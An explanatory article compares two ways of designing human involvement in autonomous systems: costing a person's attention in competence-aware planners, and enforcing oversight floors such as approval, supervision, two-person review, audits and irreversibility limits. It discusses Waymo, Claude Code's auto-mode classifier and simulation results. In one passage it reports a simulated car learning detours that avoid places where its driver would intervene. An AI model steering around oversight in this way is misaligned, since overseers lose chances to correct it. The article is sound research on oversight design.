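# Human involvement in autonomous systems: a cost to minimize or a minimum to enforce

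## What are the two ways to design human involvement?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that pursues a goal without a person directing each step. Many such systems still sometimes need people. A robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck in a corner, an office robot without arms cannot put a parcel in its own basket, and a self-driving car meets a police officer signalling traffic to stop. Designers therefore have to decide when a person takes part, and there are two broad ways to do this. One is to put a cost on human involvement, so that each use of a person's time or attention counts against a plan and the system asks for help only when the benefit outweighs that cost. The other is to set an oversight floor, a rule that a person must take part in specified situations, which the system may not give up in exchange for other benefits. The choice arises for robots, vehicles, software agents,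 and programs that professionals such as doctors and judges consult.

*Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) uses a traffic problem that shows the difference. A self-driving car with a driver on board comes up behind a parked truck on a road with one lane in each direction. To pass, the car has to enter the oncoming lane, but its sensors cannot detect oncoming traffic from behind the truck. It can stop and wait, edge out far enough to see, or go.

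Suppose the designers assign a penalty of 1,000 to a crash and, because questions take the driver's attention, a penalty of 2 to each question (both figures are invented). The car then asks only if the driver's answer would lower the chance of a crash by more than 2 in 1,000. On a clear morning, once the car has edged out and found the lane empty, an answer would barely lower the risk, so the car passes the truck on its own. In fog, an answer may lower the risk enough for the car to ask, even though the designers wrote no rule about fog.

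Now suppose a rule forbids the car from entering the oncoming lane without the driver's approval. Even though the morning is clear, the car stops, displays the manoeuvre it proposes, and waits. If the driver is on the phone, the car stays behind the truck.

Germany has had a similar rule since July 2021, when it opened public roads to driverless cars, as the Library of Congress reported in *Germany* (2021). Under the road traffic act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909, as later amended), a driverless car that can continue only by breaking traffic law must stop in as safe a place as possible. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends data to a "technical supervisor", a person who decides whether to allow the manoeuvre. The duty to stop applies even if continuing would pose no danger, as on an empty road.

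Waiting also causes problems. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes a line of 23 robotaxis in San Francisco behind a van that had apparently parked in the lane, where a double solid line kept them from passing.

### Semi-autonomous systems

The car in the example is a semi-autonomous system, which Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, defines as one that can operate autonomously under some conditions but may need human intervention to achieve its goals. He gives three reasons a person might be needed. People may observe or interpret a situation better than the machine, which is the usual reason in driving. They may be able to do things the machine cannot, such as climb stairs. Or both may be able to attempt an action that people do better, such as removing a stuck light bulb without breaking it.

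Zilberstein also separates systems by whether their plans include people. A "type I" system plans as if it were the only actor. The robot vacuum plans without accounting for the possibility that somebody could carry it upstairs. When the Mars rover Curiosity detects certain irregularities, it enters a safe mode and waits for engineers to make a new plan. A "type II" system includes human actions in its planning, along with the uncertainty about them. A type II vacuum might text its owner to ask to be moved to the second floor, and then wait.

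Only a type II system can weigh a person's time, because only its calculations include the person. Enforcing a minimum of human involvement requires a simpler machine. Curiosity's safe mode works this way, and the rover needs only a test for when to stop, with no model of its engineers. Type II planning is much harder to build because people learn, tire, make mistakes and need time to switch from other tasks.

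### Four levels of autonomy

There are several arrangements between a person doing everything and a person doing nothing. Basich and colleagues use four, which they call levels of autonomy and define by what the person does.

| Level | What the person does | At the parked truck |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Operates the system | The driver steers around the truck |
| Approval | Accepts or refuses a manoeuvre before it begins | The car waits for a yes |
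| Supervision | Watches, ready to take over | The car passes unless the driver brakes or steers |
| No supervision | Nothing is required | The car passes while the driver reads |

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that moving from approval to supervision changes the kind of human involvement, even though the step looks small in the table. Under approval, the person is a "gate", because the process produces no decision without their contribution. Under supervision, the person is a "switch" who can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. If an inattentive driver does nothing, a car that needs approval stays put, while a supervised car pulls out anyway.

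An approval gate has to fit the pace of the task, though. Basich and colleagues left the approval level out of their simulation of the overtaking problem because decisions there come second by second, and asking before every action "may be impractical or even dangerous". That objection applies less to a single approval for the whole manoeuvre, given while the car is stationary, which is roughly what the German act provides for.

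Timing is also a problem when a system switches control to a person. Zilberstein points out that a driver who gets control with too little time is unlikely to understand the situation well enough to make an informed decision. Baum and Laux give the extreme case of automatic emergency braking, which happens too fast for anyone to correct. A person can still adjust the settings beforehand, such as the distance at which the brakes engage.

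### States, policies, costs and constraints

Planning research has a compact notation for all this, and five terms are enough.

A state, written *s*, describes the situation at one moment. In the overtaking simulation, it consists of the car's position, the oncoming vehicle's position (which may be "unknown"), and whether that vehicle has given way.

An action, *a*, is something the car can do in a state: stop, edge or go. The car can take the same action with or without the driver's involvement, so Basich and colleagues pair each action with a level of autonomy, *l*. The car chooses a pair (*a*, *l*), which makes "go, with approval" and "go, unsupervised" different choices.

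A policy, π, is a complete set of instructions, one for every state: π(*s*) = (*a*, *l*).

The expected cost of a policy is the cost of the next step plus the average cost of everything that may follow, with each possible next state *s′* weighted by its probability *T*:

V^π(s) = C(s, π(s)) + Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · V^π(s′)

*C* includes a cost for human involvement. In the overtaking simulation, every action costs 1 and a crash has a high cost. The driver's involvement has a separate cost of 10 for taking the wheel, 1 for supervising, and 0 when the car acts unsupervised. Basich and colleagues include stress and exertion in this cost as well as time, because supervising a left turn may take as long as making one by hand but tire the driver differently.

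A constraint limits which choices are available. If κ(*s*, *a*) is the set of levels allowed for an action in a state, the constraint is *l* ∈ κ(*s*, *a*). When the oncoming lane is out of sight, a designer might allow "go" only under human control or with human approval. This rules out any policy that sends the car out unsupervised in that state, however low its expected cost. The planner then looks for the lowest expected cost among the remaining policies.

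One formula can therefore express both designs. The competence-aware planner of Basich and colleagues learns the lowest-cost level of autonomy for each situation within such limits, some permanent and some open to revision. One of their examples of a permanent limit is a legal ban on autonomous operation in a school zone. People who argue about costs and floors usually disagree about what belongs in *C* and what belongs in κ.

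### Scarce attention and lasting harm

The first reason to put people in *C* is that their time is scarce. The robotaxi company Waymo keeps remote staff who advise its cars in difficult situations. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of these agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles giving more than 400,000 rides a week. That works out to one agent for about 43 vehicles, and at most about 106 seconds of agent time per ride. A rule that took two minutes of an agent's attention on every ride would need more agents than Waymo had, but one that took two minutes on one ride in fifty would add little to their work. It is hard to tell from outside which of these a parked-truck rule would be closer to, because companies don't share the relevant figures. Seven of them answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, and none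 disclosed how often the assistants step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

The case for κ begins with errors that nobody can repair. Zilberstein calls a state "live" if the system can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary, and a "dead end" if it cannot reach the goal even with help. A rover waiting in safe mode with a charged battery is in a live state, but one that has drained its battery and cannot recharge it is in a dead end. The car behind the truck is in a live state and may lose a few minutes, whereas a head-on collision would put it in a dead end. Because help cannot reverse a dead end, it has to come before the action that leads to one.

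That alone does not justify requiring a minimum of human involvement, because a high enough penalty for crashing also makes a car cautious. Zilberstein's own proposal is a third arrangement, in which the planner gives priority to staying in a live state and minimizes cost second. The planner then cannot trade safety for lower cost, but the car does not have to consult anyone if it can stay safe alone.

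### Helper and authority

The driver in the example may be a helper, who gets the car past the truck, or an authority, who decides whether the car may try and can stop it. Zilberstein's account of Google's self-driving car in 2015 shows that an authority can be required even when no helper is needed. The car could complete an entire trip by itself, yet California required a steering wheel, brake pedals and a test driver capable of taking over at any time.

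Treating human involvement as a cost to minimize makes sense when the person's role is to help the system. Help is valuable for what it adds to the task, so if the car can pass the truck equally well alone, calling on the driver wastes the driver's time. Research on semi-autonomy has long treated people this way. Zilberstein cites earlier work on "bother cost", a measure of how often or for how long a system asks for human help.

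A floor suits the authority, whose job includes catching mistakes in the system's own estimates. In the invented example, the car asks the driver only if it estimates that the driver could cut the risk of a crash by more than 2 in 1,000. If it estimates 1 in 1,000 when the true figure is 10 in 1,000, it will not ask, and the driver will have no chance to correct the mistake. Basich and colleagues recognise that a robot's sensors may miss black ice on a pavement or an obstacle in dense fog, and they count it as an advantage of their design that people can impose limits even when the system cannot represent the reasons for them.

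Approval alone does not make someone an authority, however. Baum and Laux hold that a person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgment, is a component of the process rather than its overseer. They reserve "oversight" for the switch, where a person outside the process is prepared to monitor it and able to intervene. They read Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, as asking for this kind of oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. For the truck, these mean a working brake, a view of the road or good data about it, and a driver who is fit to act and intends to check.

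A car's power to reject human input doesn't by itself make the human a mere helper. Waymo's cars can reject suggestions from remote staff, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), and the German act also obliges a car to refuse a manoeuvre from its supervisor that would endanger people. The German supervisor is still an authority, because the car may not make an unlawful manoeuvre without the supervisor's release and the supervisor can deactivate the car at any time.

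Much of the disagreement over human involvement comes from treating two jobs, helper and authority, as one. Suppose an update cuts the car's requests for the driver's input to a tenth of what they were. An engineer who thinks of the driver as a helper sees a much smaller burden on the driver. A regulator may see the driver as an authority, and would then want to know which requests disappeared and whether any person judged them unnecessary. The engineer can answer that a driver who has to approve every harmless pass has less attention left for the dangerous one. Both may be right, and the same driver is usually doing both jobs. Basich and colleagues call the person in their model the "human authority" but also penalize the system for using that person's time. Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles but regard the combination as a design problem, since someone busy making a process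 work is badly placed to judge it.

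## How does a competence-aware planner decide when to involve a person?

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) introduced the competence-aware system, a planner that looks for the level of autonomy with the lowest cost in each situation. The same group extended it in 2022. In a car with such a planner, the driver is a helper whose time the planner tries to save, and also decides which levels of autonomy the car may use.

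### Three models in one planner

The planner combines a model of the task, a model of the levels of autonomy, and a model of the person.

The domain model describes the task as if nobody were there to help. It consists of the states, actions, probabilities *T* and costs *C* introduced earlier, plus a starting state and one or more goals. The problem is to reach a goal at the lowest average cost, which researchers call a stochastic shortest path problem.

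The autonomy model contains the four levels of autonomy, a constraint κ on their use called the autonomy profile, and a "cost of autonomy", μ. This last term covers burdens that come with a level but do not fall on the person. If a car has to wait for a remote operator to become free, the delay belongs in μ. Basich and colleagues give examples of limits that designers might write into κ. One stops a car from driving itself in snow, which interferes with its sensors. Another stops the car from handing control to a drowsy driver, so it restricts human involvement instead of requiring it.

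The feedback model describes what the person does. The person can give four signals: approval, disapproval, an override (braking, accelerating or steering) and no feedback. The feedback profile, λ, gives the probability of each signal for a given state, action and level. A second function, τ, gives the probable next state when the person takes over, and a third, ρ, gives the cost to the person. A new system has no reliable values for λ and τ, so it must estimate them from experience. It treats each signal as a labelled example, such as a record that the driver braked in a particular state at a particular level.

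The feedback profile and both added costs also depend on the system's previous level. A driver who has been supervising may be less likely to override, because they have a better idea of what the car is doing. Designers can also add a small penalty for switching levels to keep control from bouncing back and forth.

The planner adds up the three kinds of cost, each with a weight:

total cost = w₁·C + w₂·μ + w₃·ρ

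Raising w₃ gives the driver's effort more weight relative to delay, so the car involves the driver less. The theory doesn't set the weights, so somebody has to decide how much a driver's attention matters. Basich and colleagues mention two alternatives to a weighted sum, ranking the costs by priority and capping some of them, but warn that their proofs may not carry over.

### How a refusal or an override enters the plan

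Each level of autonomy has its own rule for what may happen next. In the 2020 version, these are the probabilities that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*:

| Level | Probability of reaching *s′* |
|---|---|
| Human control | τ(s, a, s′) |
| Approval | λ(approval) · T(s, a, s′) + λ(disapproval) · [s′ = s] |
| Supervision | λ(no feedback) · T(s, a, s′) + λ(override) · τ(s, a, s′) |
| No supervision | T(s, a, s′) |

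The bracket [s′ = s] equals 1 if the state has not changed and 0 otherwise, so a refusal leaves the car where it was. An override takes the car wherever the person drives it. The 2022 version changes the model so that an approved action runs under supervision and a person who happens to be watching may override an unsupervised car.

Suppose a driver refuses nine out of ten requests to pass a truck in fog. Asking then takes up the driver's attention and usually leaves the car behind the truck. Once the planner has learned this, it rates asking as a poor choice and may immediately give the driver control or take another road instead. It can account for refusals before the car asks anything because it treats them as a predictable part of the environment, like traffic.

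A car that could act only with approval might never reach its destination. Basich and colleagues prove this with the simplest case, a system with one level of autonomy and a person who says no to everything. They fix this by including a level such as human control, at which a person can finish any task, though possibly at a high cost.

### Competence as the cheapest level

The central definition of the model is

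χ(s, a) = argmin over *l* of q(s, (a, l); λᴴ)

Here λᴴ stands for the true probabilities that the person will approve, refuse or override, and *q* is the expected total cost of taking action *a* at level *l* now and following the best policy afterwards. The competence χ is the level of autonomy that would have the lowest *q* if the planner had these exact probabilities.

Competence here describes the person and the machine together, rather than the machine's ability alone. If a driver takes the wheel at every left turn, the car's competence at left turns is low, even if the car can make them well by itself. Basich and colleagues accept this consequence and write that the system "is only as competent as the human authority believes it to be". One of their reasons is that, under this definition, designers don't have to choose an arbitrary score above which a system counts as competent.

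The definition can also allow too little supervision. A driver who trusts the car too much rarely overrides it, so the planner predicts few objections to acting with less supervision. Basich and colleagues rule this out by assuming that people respond appropriately to each situation, apart from some random error.

The level of autonomy with the lowest cost may not be the highest one the person permits. For example, a driver might let the car turn under supervision but distrust it enough to keep interrupting. Driving by hand could then have a lower total cost.

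### One decision at an intersection

The 2022 paper includes a simulation of a car driving around a map of Amherst, Massachusetts, and provides enough of the costs to work through a left turn. The turn itself costs 10. Human control adds 10, approval adds 2, supervision adds 1, and operating without supervision adds nothing. A refusal costs a further 3 and an override a further 10. Manoeuvres at intersections always succeed. The table sets every weight to 1 and leaves out the rest of the trip, which is the same whoever makes the turn.

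| Level | Driver certain to accept | Driver certain to object |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | 20 | 20 |
| Approval | 12 | 25 |
| Supervision | 11 | 21 |
| No supervision | 10 | 10 |

The 25 is the total if the driver refuses and then makes the turn by hand: 2 for the request, 3 for the refusal and 20 for the turn.

No supervision has the lowest cost in both columns. Its cost is 10 regardless of what the driver thinks, because the simulation assumes that nobody overrides an unsupervised car and includes no accidents at intersections. Learning more about the driver cannot change that result. The same seems to hold for overtaking, even though an attempt can fail. On the narrowest roads, an attempt costs 1 and succeeds one time in five. If a failed attempt leaves the car where it was, passing an obstruction unsupervised costs 5 on average, compared with 11 under human control.

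Only the autonomy profile, κ, and the driver's permission keep the driver involved at an intersection. At the start, κ allows human control, approval and supervision, but not the unsupervised level. Supervision has a cost of 11 plus 10 times the probability of an override, which is lower than the cost of human control as long as that probability is below 90%. A car following these figures would keep attempting the turn even if the driver grabbed the wheel four times out of five.

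The same arithmetic may help to explain why the planner in Basich and colleagues' simulations needed roughly twice as many signals to learn the preferences of a less consistent driver as it did with more consistent ones. Each simulated driver followed fixed rules with a given consistency and otherwise responded at random. The less consistent driver had a consistency of 0.8, so it overrode a turn it objected to 90% of the time (80% by rule, plus half of the remaining 20%). At that rate, supervision and human control cost exactly the same, and it is hard to tell from noisy data which of two levels is better when their costs are so close.

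The definition of competence is also in some tension with the way the experiment applies it. Under the formula, the car's competence at every intersection is the no-supervision level, because that level always has the lowest cost. In the experiment, though, Basich and colleagues count human control as the correct level wherever the simulated driver would object. The definition and the experiment agree only if the cost comparison is limited to levels the driver permits.

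Designers could make this starting limit a minimum for oversight by permanently barring the unsupervised level in places such as intersections with pedestrians. If the driver accepts every turn, this minimum would cost 1 per turn when it requires supervision and 2 when it requires approval.

In the overtaking simulation, where the car can crash, the costs alone can give the planner a reason to involve the driver.

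### Asking permission to do more alone

κ is not always permanent. The car may start with a cautious profile and extend it, through a procedure called gated exploration. For a given state and action, it works as follows:

1. The planner picks a level at random from those it may already use and those next to them in the order of autonomy. Cheaper levels are more likely to come up.
2. If κ already allows the level, nothing changes.
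3. If κ does not allow it, the system asks the person for permission.
4. After a yes, the system adds the level to κ for that state and action. After a no, κ stays as it was.

In the basic version of step 1, the probability of each level is proportional to exp(−*q*). Once the planner has learned that the driver accepts a turn, the unsupervised level has a probability of about two in three, using the figures from the intersection. The costs assigned to involving a person therefore also push the planner to ask for more autonomy.

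In an example from Basich and colleagues, a car can initially overtake at any level of autonomy except unsupervised. It learns that the driver hardly ever overrides it by day, with a clear view and little traffic, so it requests permission to overtake unsupervised under those conditions only.

They call a system "level-safe" if it can never use a level that the person would not allow. Formally, κ(s, a) ⊆ κᴴ(s, a) for every state and action, where κᴴ(s, a) is the set of levels the person would allow. They prove that a system that starts level-safe and follows gated exploration remains level-safe, because each level added to κ needs the person's approval and the person approves only levels in κᴴ.

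The proposition is weaker than its name may suggest, because it concerns who authorized a level, not accidents. Also, κᴴ includes every level that the person would allow "with nonzero probability", so a level that a driver approves once by mistake counts as allowed.

As defined, gated exploration also only adds levels to κ and has no step for withdrawing one if circumstances change. In *Competence-Aware Systems for Long-Term Autonomy*, Basich (2020) suggests a partial remedy for software updates, which is to move every affected state back to a lower level so that the system has to regain its autonomy.

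The procedure also doesn't mark any limits as permanent, although the model allows for them. Applied literally, it could have a car ask its driver for permission to drive itself through a school zone where the law forbids it. To make a limit last, designers would have to exclude that level of autonomy from exploration or rely on every driver to refuse every time, which maintains a minimum of human oversight only as long as drivers keep refusing.

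Designers also have to choose the starting profile. If κ allows only one level in each situation, the planner has no choice of level and may never reach the best policy. If κ allows every level, the car can drive unsupervised from its first day. Basich and colleagues recommend tight limits where failure could do serious harm, as near pedestrians or in poor visibility, and looser ones on roads such as highways if early tests show a low risk. They add that designers may not need κ if the person reliably overrides everything the limits would forbid, but then the driver has to keep the car safe instead of the designers.

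### The convergence theorem and its assumptions

A planner is "level-optimal" if it uses the lowest-cost level, as defined by χ, in every state. Basich and colleagues proved in 2020 that a system using gated exploration approaches level-optimality as it gathers more feedback, whatever it first assumes about the person.

If the person's responses follow fixed probabilities, the estimate λ approaches the true λᴴ as examples accumulate, just as the share of heads approaches a coin's true probability over many tosses. Eventually, another signal is not expected to change which level appears to have the lowest cost. The planner can then stop exploring and choose the lowest-cost level that κ allows. By then, exploration will have added the right level to κ, provided the person was willing to permit it and every level on the way to it.

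The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The person gives mostly the same response in the same situation.
- The probabilities behind those responses do not change over time.
- Every combination of state and action keeps coming up.
- The person would permit each level between the starting profile and the cheapest one.

Basich and colleagues concede that the second assumption may be unrealistic, since people revise their opinion of a machine as they watch it work. They expect opinions to settle eventually if the machine's abilities stay the same, and they suggest a training period and standard criteria for feedback to speed this up. But regular software updates may change a car's abilities before opinions settle.

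The third assumption matters most for safety because some situations in which people want a say are rare. In the 2020 overtaking simulation, about 10% of states came up too rarely, if at all, for the car to learn the right level for them. The theorem describes what happens in the long run, so it offers little reassurance about the first time the car encounters a child running into the road.

Even a planner that meets all four conditions may end up relying heavily on people. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) points out that the convergence result "says nothing about the quality" of the competence the system reaches. For example, a robot might be able to open push doors but not pull doors, and have a model that does not distinguish the two. Its supervisor sensibly approves attempts to open push doors and refuses attempts to open pull doors.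 These answers look random to the robot, so it may settle on asking for help at every door. That is the right policy given what the robot can represent, and it is consistent with the convergence theorem.

### Fewer requests and different routes

The 2020 paper tested the planner on a simulated robot that delivers parcels on a campus, with crosswalks and doors in its way. At these obstacles the robot could at first use only human control or approval. Elsewhere it could act unsupervised. When it repeated a single delivery, its actions divided among the levels as follows:

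| Level | Episode 0 | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Approval | 45.8% | 12.5% | none | none |
| Supervision | none | 50.0% | none | none |
| No supervision | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

The robot stopped asking for approval, and the share of unsupervised actions roughly doubled. Supervision was temporary, accounting for half of all actions at episode 25 and none by episode 100. At the end, the robot still left some actions to human control, the same share as at the beginning. Basich and colleagues caution that the two middle levels, approval and supervision, disappeared because of the costs in this task.

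The robot needed about 275 feedback signals to learn the single delivery almost perfectly, and about 375 when the start and destination changed at random. These signals came from help the robot needed anyway, so nobody had to do extra work to train it. In the overtaking task, fewer than 60 signals brought the simulated car to the right level in almost 90% of states. The car eventually overtook without supervision, and from then on it received no feedback.

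The 2022 navigation simulation compared the planner with a car that always drove under supervision and ignored the driver's reactions when planning. On a fixed route, the competence-aware car lowered its average cost after fewer than 40 signals. Over 100 random trips, the driver of the other car had to keep giving feedback at a steady rate.

The competence-aware car also changed its routes, and by the hundredth trip it tended to avoid downtown Amherst and the university, where there were many pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads. Nobody programmed these detours. In the simulation, an unsupervised turn has a cost of 10 and a turn under human control has a cost of 20. Ignoring the cost of the road between intersections, a detour with one extra unsupervised turn therefore has the same total cost as the original route if it saves the driver from taking control once. These costs don't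 determine whether a car should be free to avoid places where people would want to intervene.

*Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2021) describes how a physical robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot3, learned which doors it needed a person to open as it crossed a room. It first took the shortest path and needed help with a pull door. On its second route, it got through a push door but needed help with another pull door. Once it had identified the type of door as the deciding factor, it took a longer route that had only push doors.

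The simulations leave the human side of the design largely untested, because every driver and supervisor in them was a program. A program also granted permission in the 2022 experiments, allowing the car to drive unsupervised if the likelihood of an override was below 15% in the navigation task or 5% in the overtaking task. At intersections, where the costs always favour driving alone, a threshold chosen by the researchers therefore determined when the car could do so. A real driver might start approving every request after being asked many times, or refuse on principle, and these experiments cannot show which is more likely.

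### What two safety drivers reacted to

Evidence from a real car is limited. Basich reported in 2020 that the team had tested an initial version of the planner on a working prototype. In the 2022 paper, Basich and colleagues analysed overrides by two safety drivers, who braked or accelerated while supervising the car. For each driver, they calculated how strongly three types of override correlated with the 11 situational features the planner used. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

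The two drivers reacted to different things. The second driver's strongest correlation was −0.549, but the same feature and type of override had a correlation of only −0.168 for the first. Another feature had correlations of opposite sign, −0.146 for the first driver and 0.255 for the second. A planner that had learned from one driver would probably have predicted the other badly.

None of the features explained much of the variation. The paper states that no correlation exceeded 0.4 in either direction, but its own figures include −0.410 and −0.549. Even a correlation of −0.549 accounts for only about 30% of the variation. Experts had chosen the features, yet the drivers were evidently responding inconsistently or to things the planner did not represent. This preliminary analysis covered two drivers, so it shows that drivers can differ this much, but not how much they usually do.

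The group therefore let the planner add features. When it cannot confidently predict a person's feedback in some state, it searches the sensor data that its model does not yet use for a feature that would explain the feedback. It tests the candidate on feedback it had set aside, and adds the feature to its model if the predictions improve enough. In the simulated campus, Basich and colleagues withheld four features that the supervisor relied on, such as door size and crosswalk visibility. The planner found all four and came to use the right level in nearly all states. A version that could not add features stayed at about 93% and needed feedback at the same rate throughout.

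A planner can get better at predicting the driver without getting better at judging safety. In one example from the 2022 paper, the car is safely waiting for oncoming traffic, but the driver feels pressure from the queue of cars behind and takes the wheel. A planner that can add features will learn, correctly, that a queue makes this impatient driver likely to override it, and it may then hand over control sooner. The feedback signal doesn't distinguish an override that prevents a crash from one that relieves embarrassment, so the planner penalizes both equally.

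### Work since 2022

Carmakers took an early interest in the model. Nissan North America, Renault and the University of Massachusetts describe it in a patent application, *Introspective Competence Modeling for AV Decision Making* (Basich, Witwicki and colleagues, 2021).

Basich's doctoral thesis, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* (2023), relaxes several of the assumptions. It extends the planner to situations the system can only partly observe. It also replaces the single human authority with several different operators whose condition can change, and shows that the theoretical guarantees still hold. This is closer to a remote assistance centre, where one operator may be fresh and another at the end of a shift. In the original model, people could only react to the current action, but the thesis also lets them give feedback in advance, based on what they expect the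 system to do next.

Another line of research derives competence from the machine's assessment of itself. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) proposes "machine self-confidence", a set of indicators that a system computes from its information about the world, itself and its ability to carry out a task. A driver's nervousness need not lower these indicators. But they depend on the system's information about its own limits, and a person may see black ice that the sensors miss.

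Recent frameworks for software agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as databases, separate a system's capability from the autonomy it is given, while χ combines them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that need not follow from capability. A highly capable agent can stop regularly for feedback, and a weak one can run alone on a simple, well-defined task. The paper's five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) starts from this distinction and grades capability on a separate scale. It places an assistant for energy operations at the third level, "Junior Operator", because the assistant writes and runs its own database queries but follows an established workflow to route each request to a specialist program.

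With separate grades, an engineer can tell whether an agent needs approval because it performs badly or because someone has chosen to require approval. A competence-aware system may give a person control at an intersection because the car turns poorly, because the driver is nervous, or because the driver has never given permission, and an engineer cannot tell which from χ alone.

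## How is a minimum of human oversight built, and what triggers it?

With an oversight floor, an engineer can see why a person takes part, because the designers have written down the situations and what the person must do in them. In the notation introduced earlier, the trigger is a test *g* that equals 1 when a situation falls under the floor and 0 otherwise. The floor is then the rule

if g(s, a) = 1, then l ∈ M

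where *M* is the set of levels with enough human involvement, for example human control and approval. Designers can write this into the autonomy profile, κ, as a permanent limit. They also have to choose a safe fallback, which is what the system does while nobody is available.

### Four forms of oversight floor

| Form | What it guarantees | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | Nothing happens without a yes | The system waits for every answer |
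| Live supervision | Someone can step in during the action | None, but a person has to watch throughout |
| Confirmation by two people | One person alone cannot release the action | The system waits for the slower person, or for both in turn |
| Random audit | Every decision has a known chance of review | None if the review comes afterwards |

An approval rule guarantees that somebody answered, but not that they examined the request. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Reviewing every command also becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. When a program screened commands instead, the agent worked nine times longer between interruptions.

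Live supervision avoids the wait but uses far more of a person's attention. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) had ten volunteers supervise three simulated robots that threaded rings onto a cylinder. When the volunteers had to watch all three and decide when to step in, the robots completed an average of 5.1 tasks per session. When the robots called for help instead, they completed 9.2, and the volunteers had time for a card game between calls. Each robot stood idle for about 26 of 350 time steps. The result depended on a good trigger, though. With an older one, the robots completed only 3.0 tasks.

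A second reviewer helps more when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each misses one dangerous request in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss one in a hundred. If the second trusts the first, the rate stays at one in ten. Adding a second reviewer also blocks more harmless requests. If each wrongly refuses 5%, together they will stop almost 10%. The EU AI Act requires review by two people for some biometric identification.

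Random audits give much weaker protection for any single decision. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions, 100 of them harmful, and auditors check a random 2%. On average they find two of the harmful ones, and they have a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of finding none. They get a rough idea of how often the system goes wrong, but the other harmful decisions stand. Audits are therefore more useful for checking whether another form of minimum oversight works than for preventing irreversible harm.

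### High stakes

The simplest way to trigger oversight of high-stakes actions is to list them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code originally asked users before running commands or modifying files. In auto mode, a program called a classifier allows or blocks actions instead. It starts with more than 20 rules in four categories, according to gu-log (2026): destroying or leaking data, weakening security, crossing trust boundaries, and bypassing review or affecting other people. Users can add exceptions, such as installing software that the project already lists.

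A list of actions that require human approval doesn't depend on the system's estimate of the risk, so a car with "entering the oncoming lane" on its list requests approval even when it underestimates the danger. But a list ignores context. For example, an agent may use the same command to delete a temporary file or a customer database.

Severity classes reduce the number of approval requests by ranking actions by the harm they could do and requiring a person only for the top ranks. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this idea on 2,158 recorded runs of software agents, some of which contained attacks, by calculating when different rules would have required approval. A rule limited to high-severity actions would have triggered 1,087 requests in 1,209 harmless runs, about two-fifths fewer than the 1,895 triggered by a rule based on whether an action reads or changes something.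 But it would have caught only 9 of the 29 harmful actions that they could trace to an attack, half of the 18 caught by the broader rule.

### Irreversibility

Designers can't list every irreversible action in advance, so some researchers have tried to build systems that learn which actions they can't undo. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) defines an action's degree of reversibility, φ(s, a), as the probability that the agent gets back to state *s* after taking action *a*, if it then does whatever makes returning most likely. A value of 1 means the agent can always return, and 0 means it never can.

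Calculating φ exactly is hard, but the order of events gives a clue. A broken vase always comes after an intact one, while an open door comes both before and after a closed one. The method works as follows:

1. Take pairs of observations, not too far apart in time, from recordings of the agent's behaviour.
2. Shuffle each pair and train a neural network to predict which observation came first.
3. For each action, estimate the probability that the original state comes after the state the action leads to. A value near 0.5 means there is no fixed order, and a value near 0 means the change seems to go one way.
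4. Penalize or reject actions whose score is below a threshold, β.

Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that the score is at least half the probability that the agent will return if it keeps behaving as before. An exact score of 0.05 therefore means the chance of return is at most 10%. A high score doesn't prove that an action is easy to undo, because the result only sets an upper limit on that chance.

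They used this score to build both a penalty and a hard limit. The penalty lowers the reward for actions that are hard to reverse, but the agent still takes them if the reward is large enough. The limit rejects such actions and draws another until one passes. If the program referred the decision to a person when it rejected an action, the limit would be a minimum of human oversight.

In one test, an agent had to cross a lawn where each step on the grass ruined it. With the limit set at 0.2, the agent learned to reach its goal without ruining any grass during training, although it learned more slowly. But the network had already learned about grass from recordings of an agent that moved at random, so a system must be allowed to cause damage in simulation before it can learn to prevent it in the real world.

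The score also depends on how the agent usually behaves. In the puzzle game Sokoban, undoing one push of a box against a wall can take 17 moves, and an agent that never makes such a detour may learn that the push is permanent. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) makes this criticism and instead counts how often an agent returns to a state within a chosen number of steps. Its program also puts the agent back where it was after a bad move. This cut falls from a simulated cliff by more than 99.8%, but it was possible only because the cliff was simulated.

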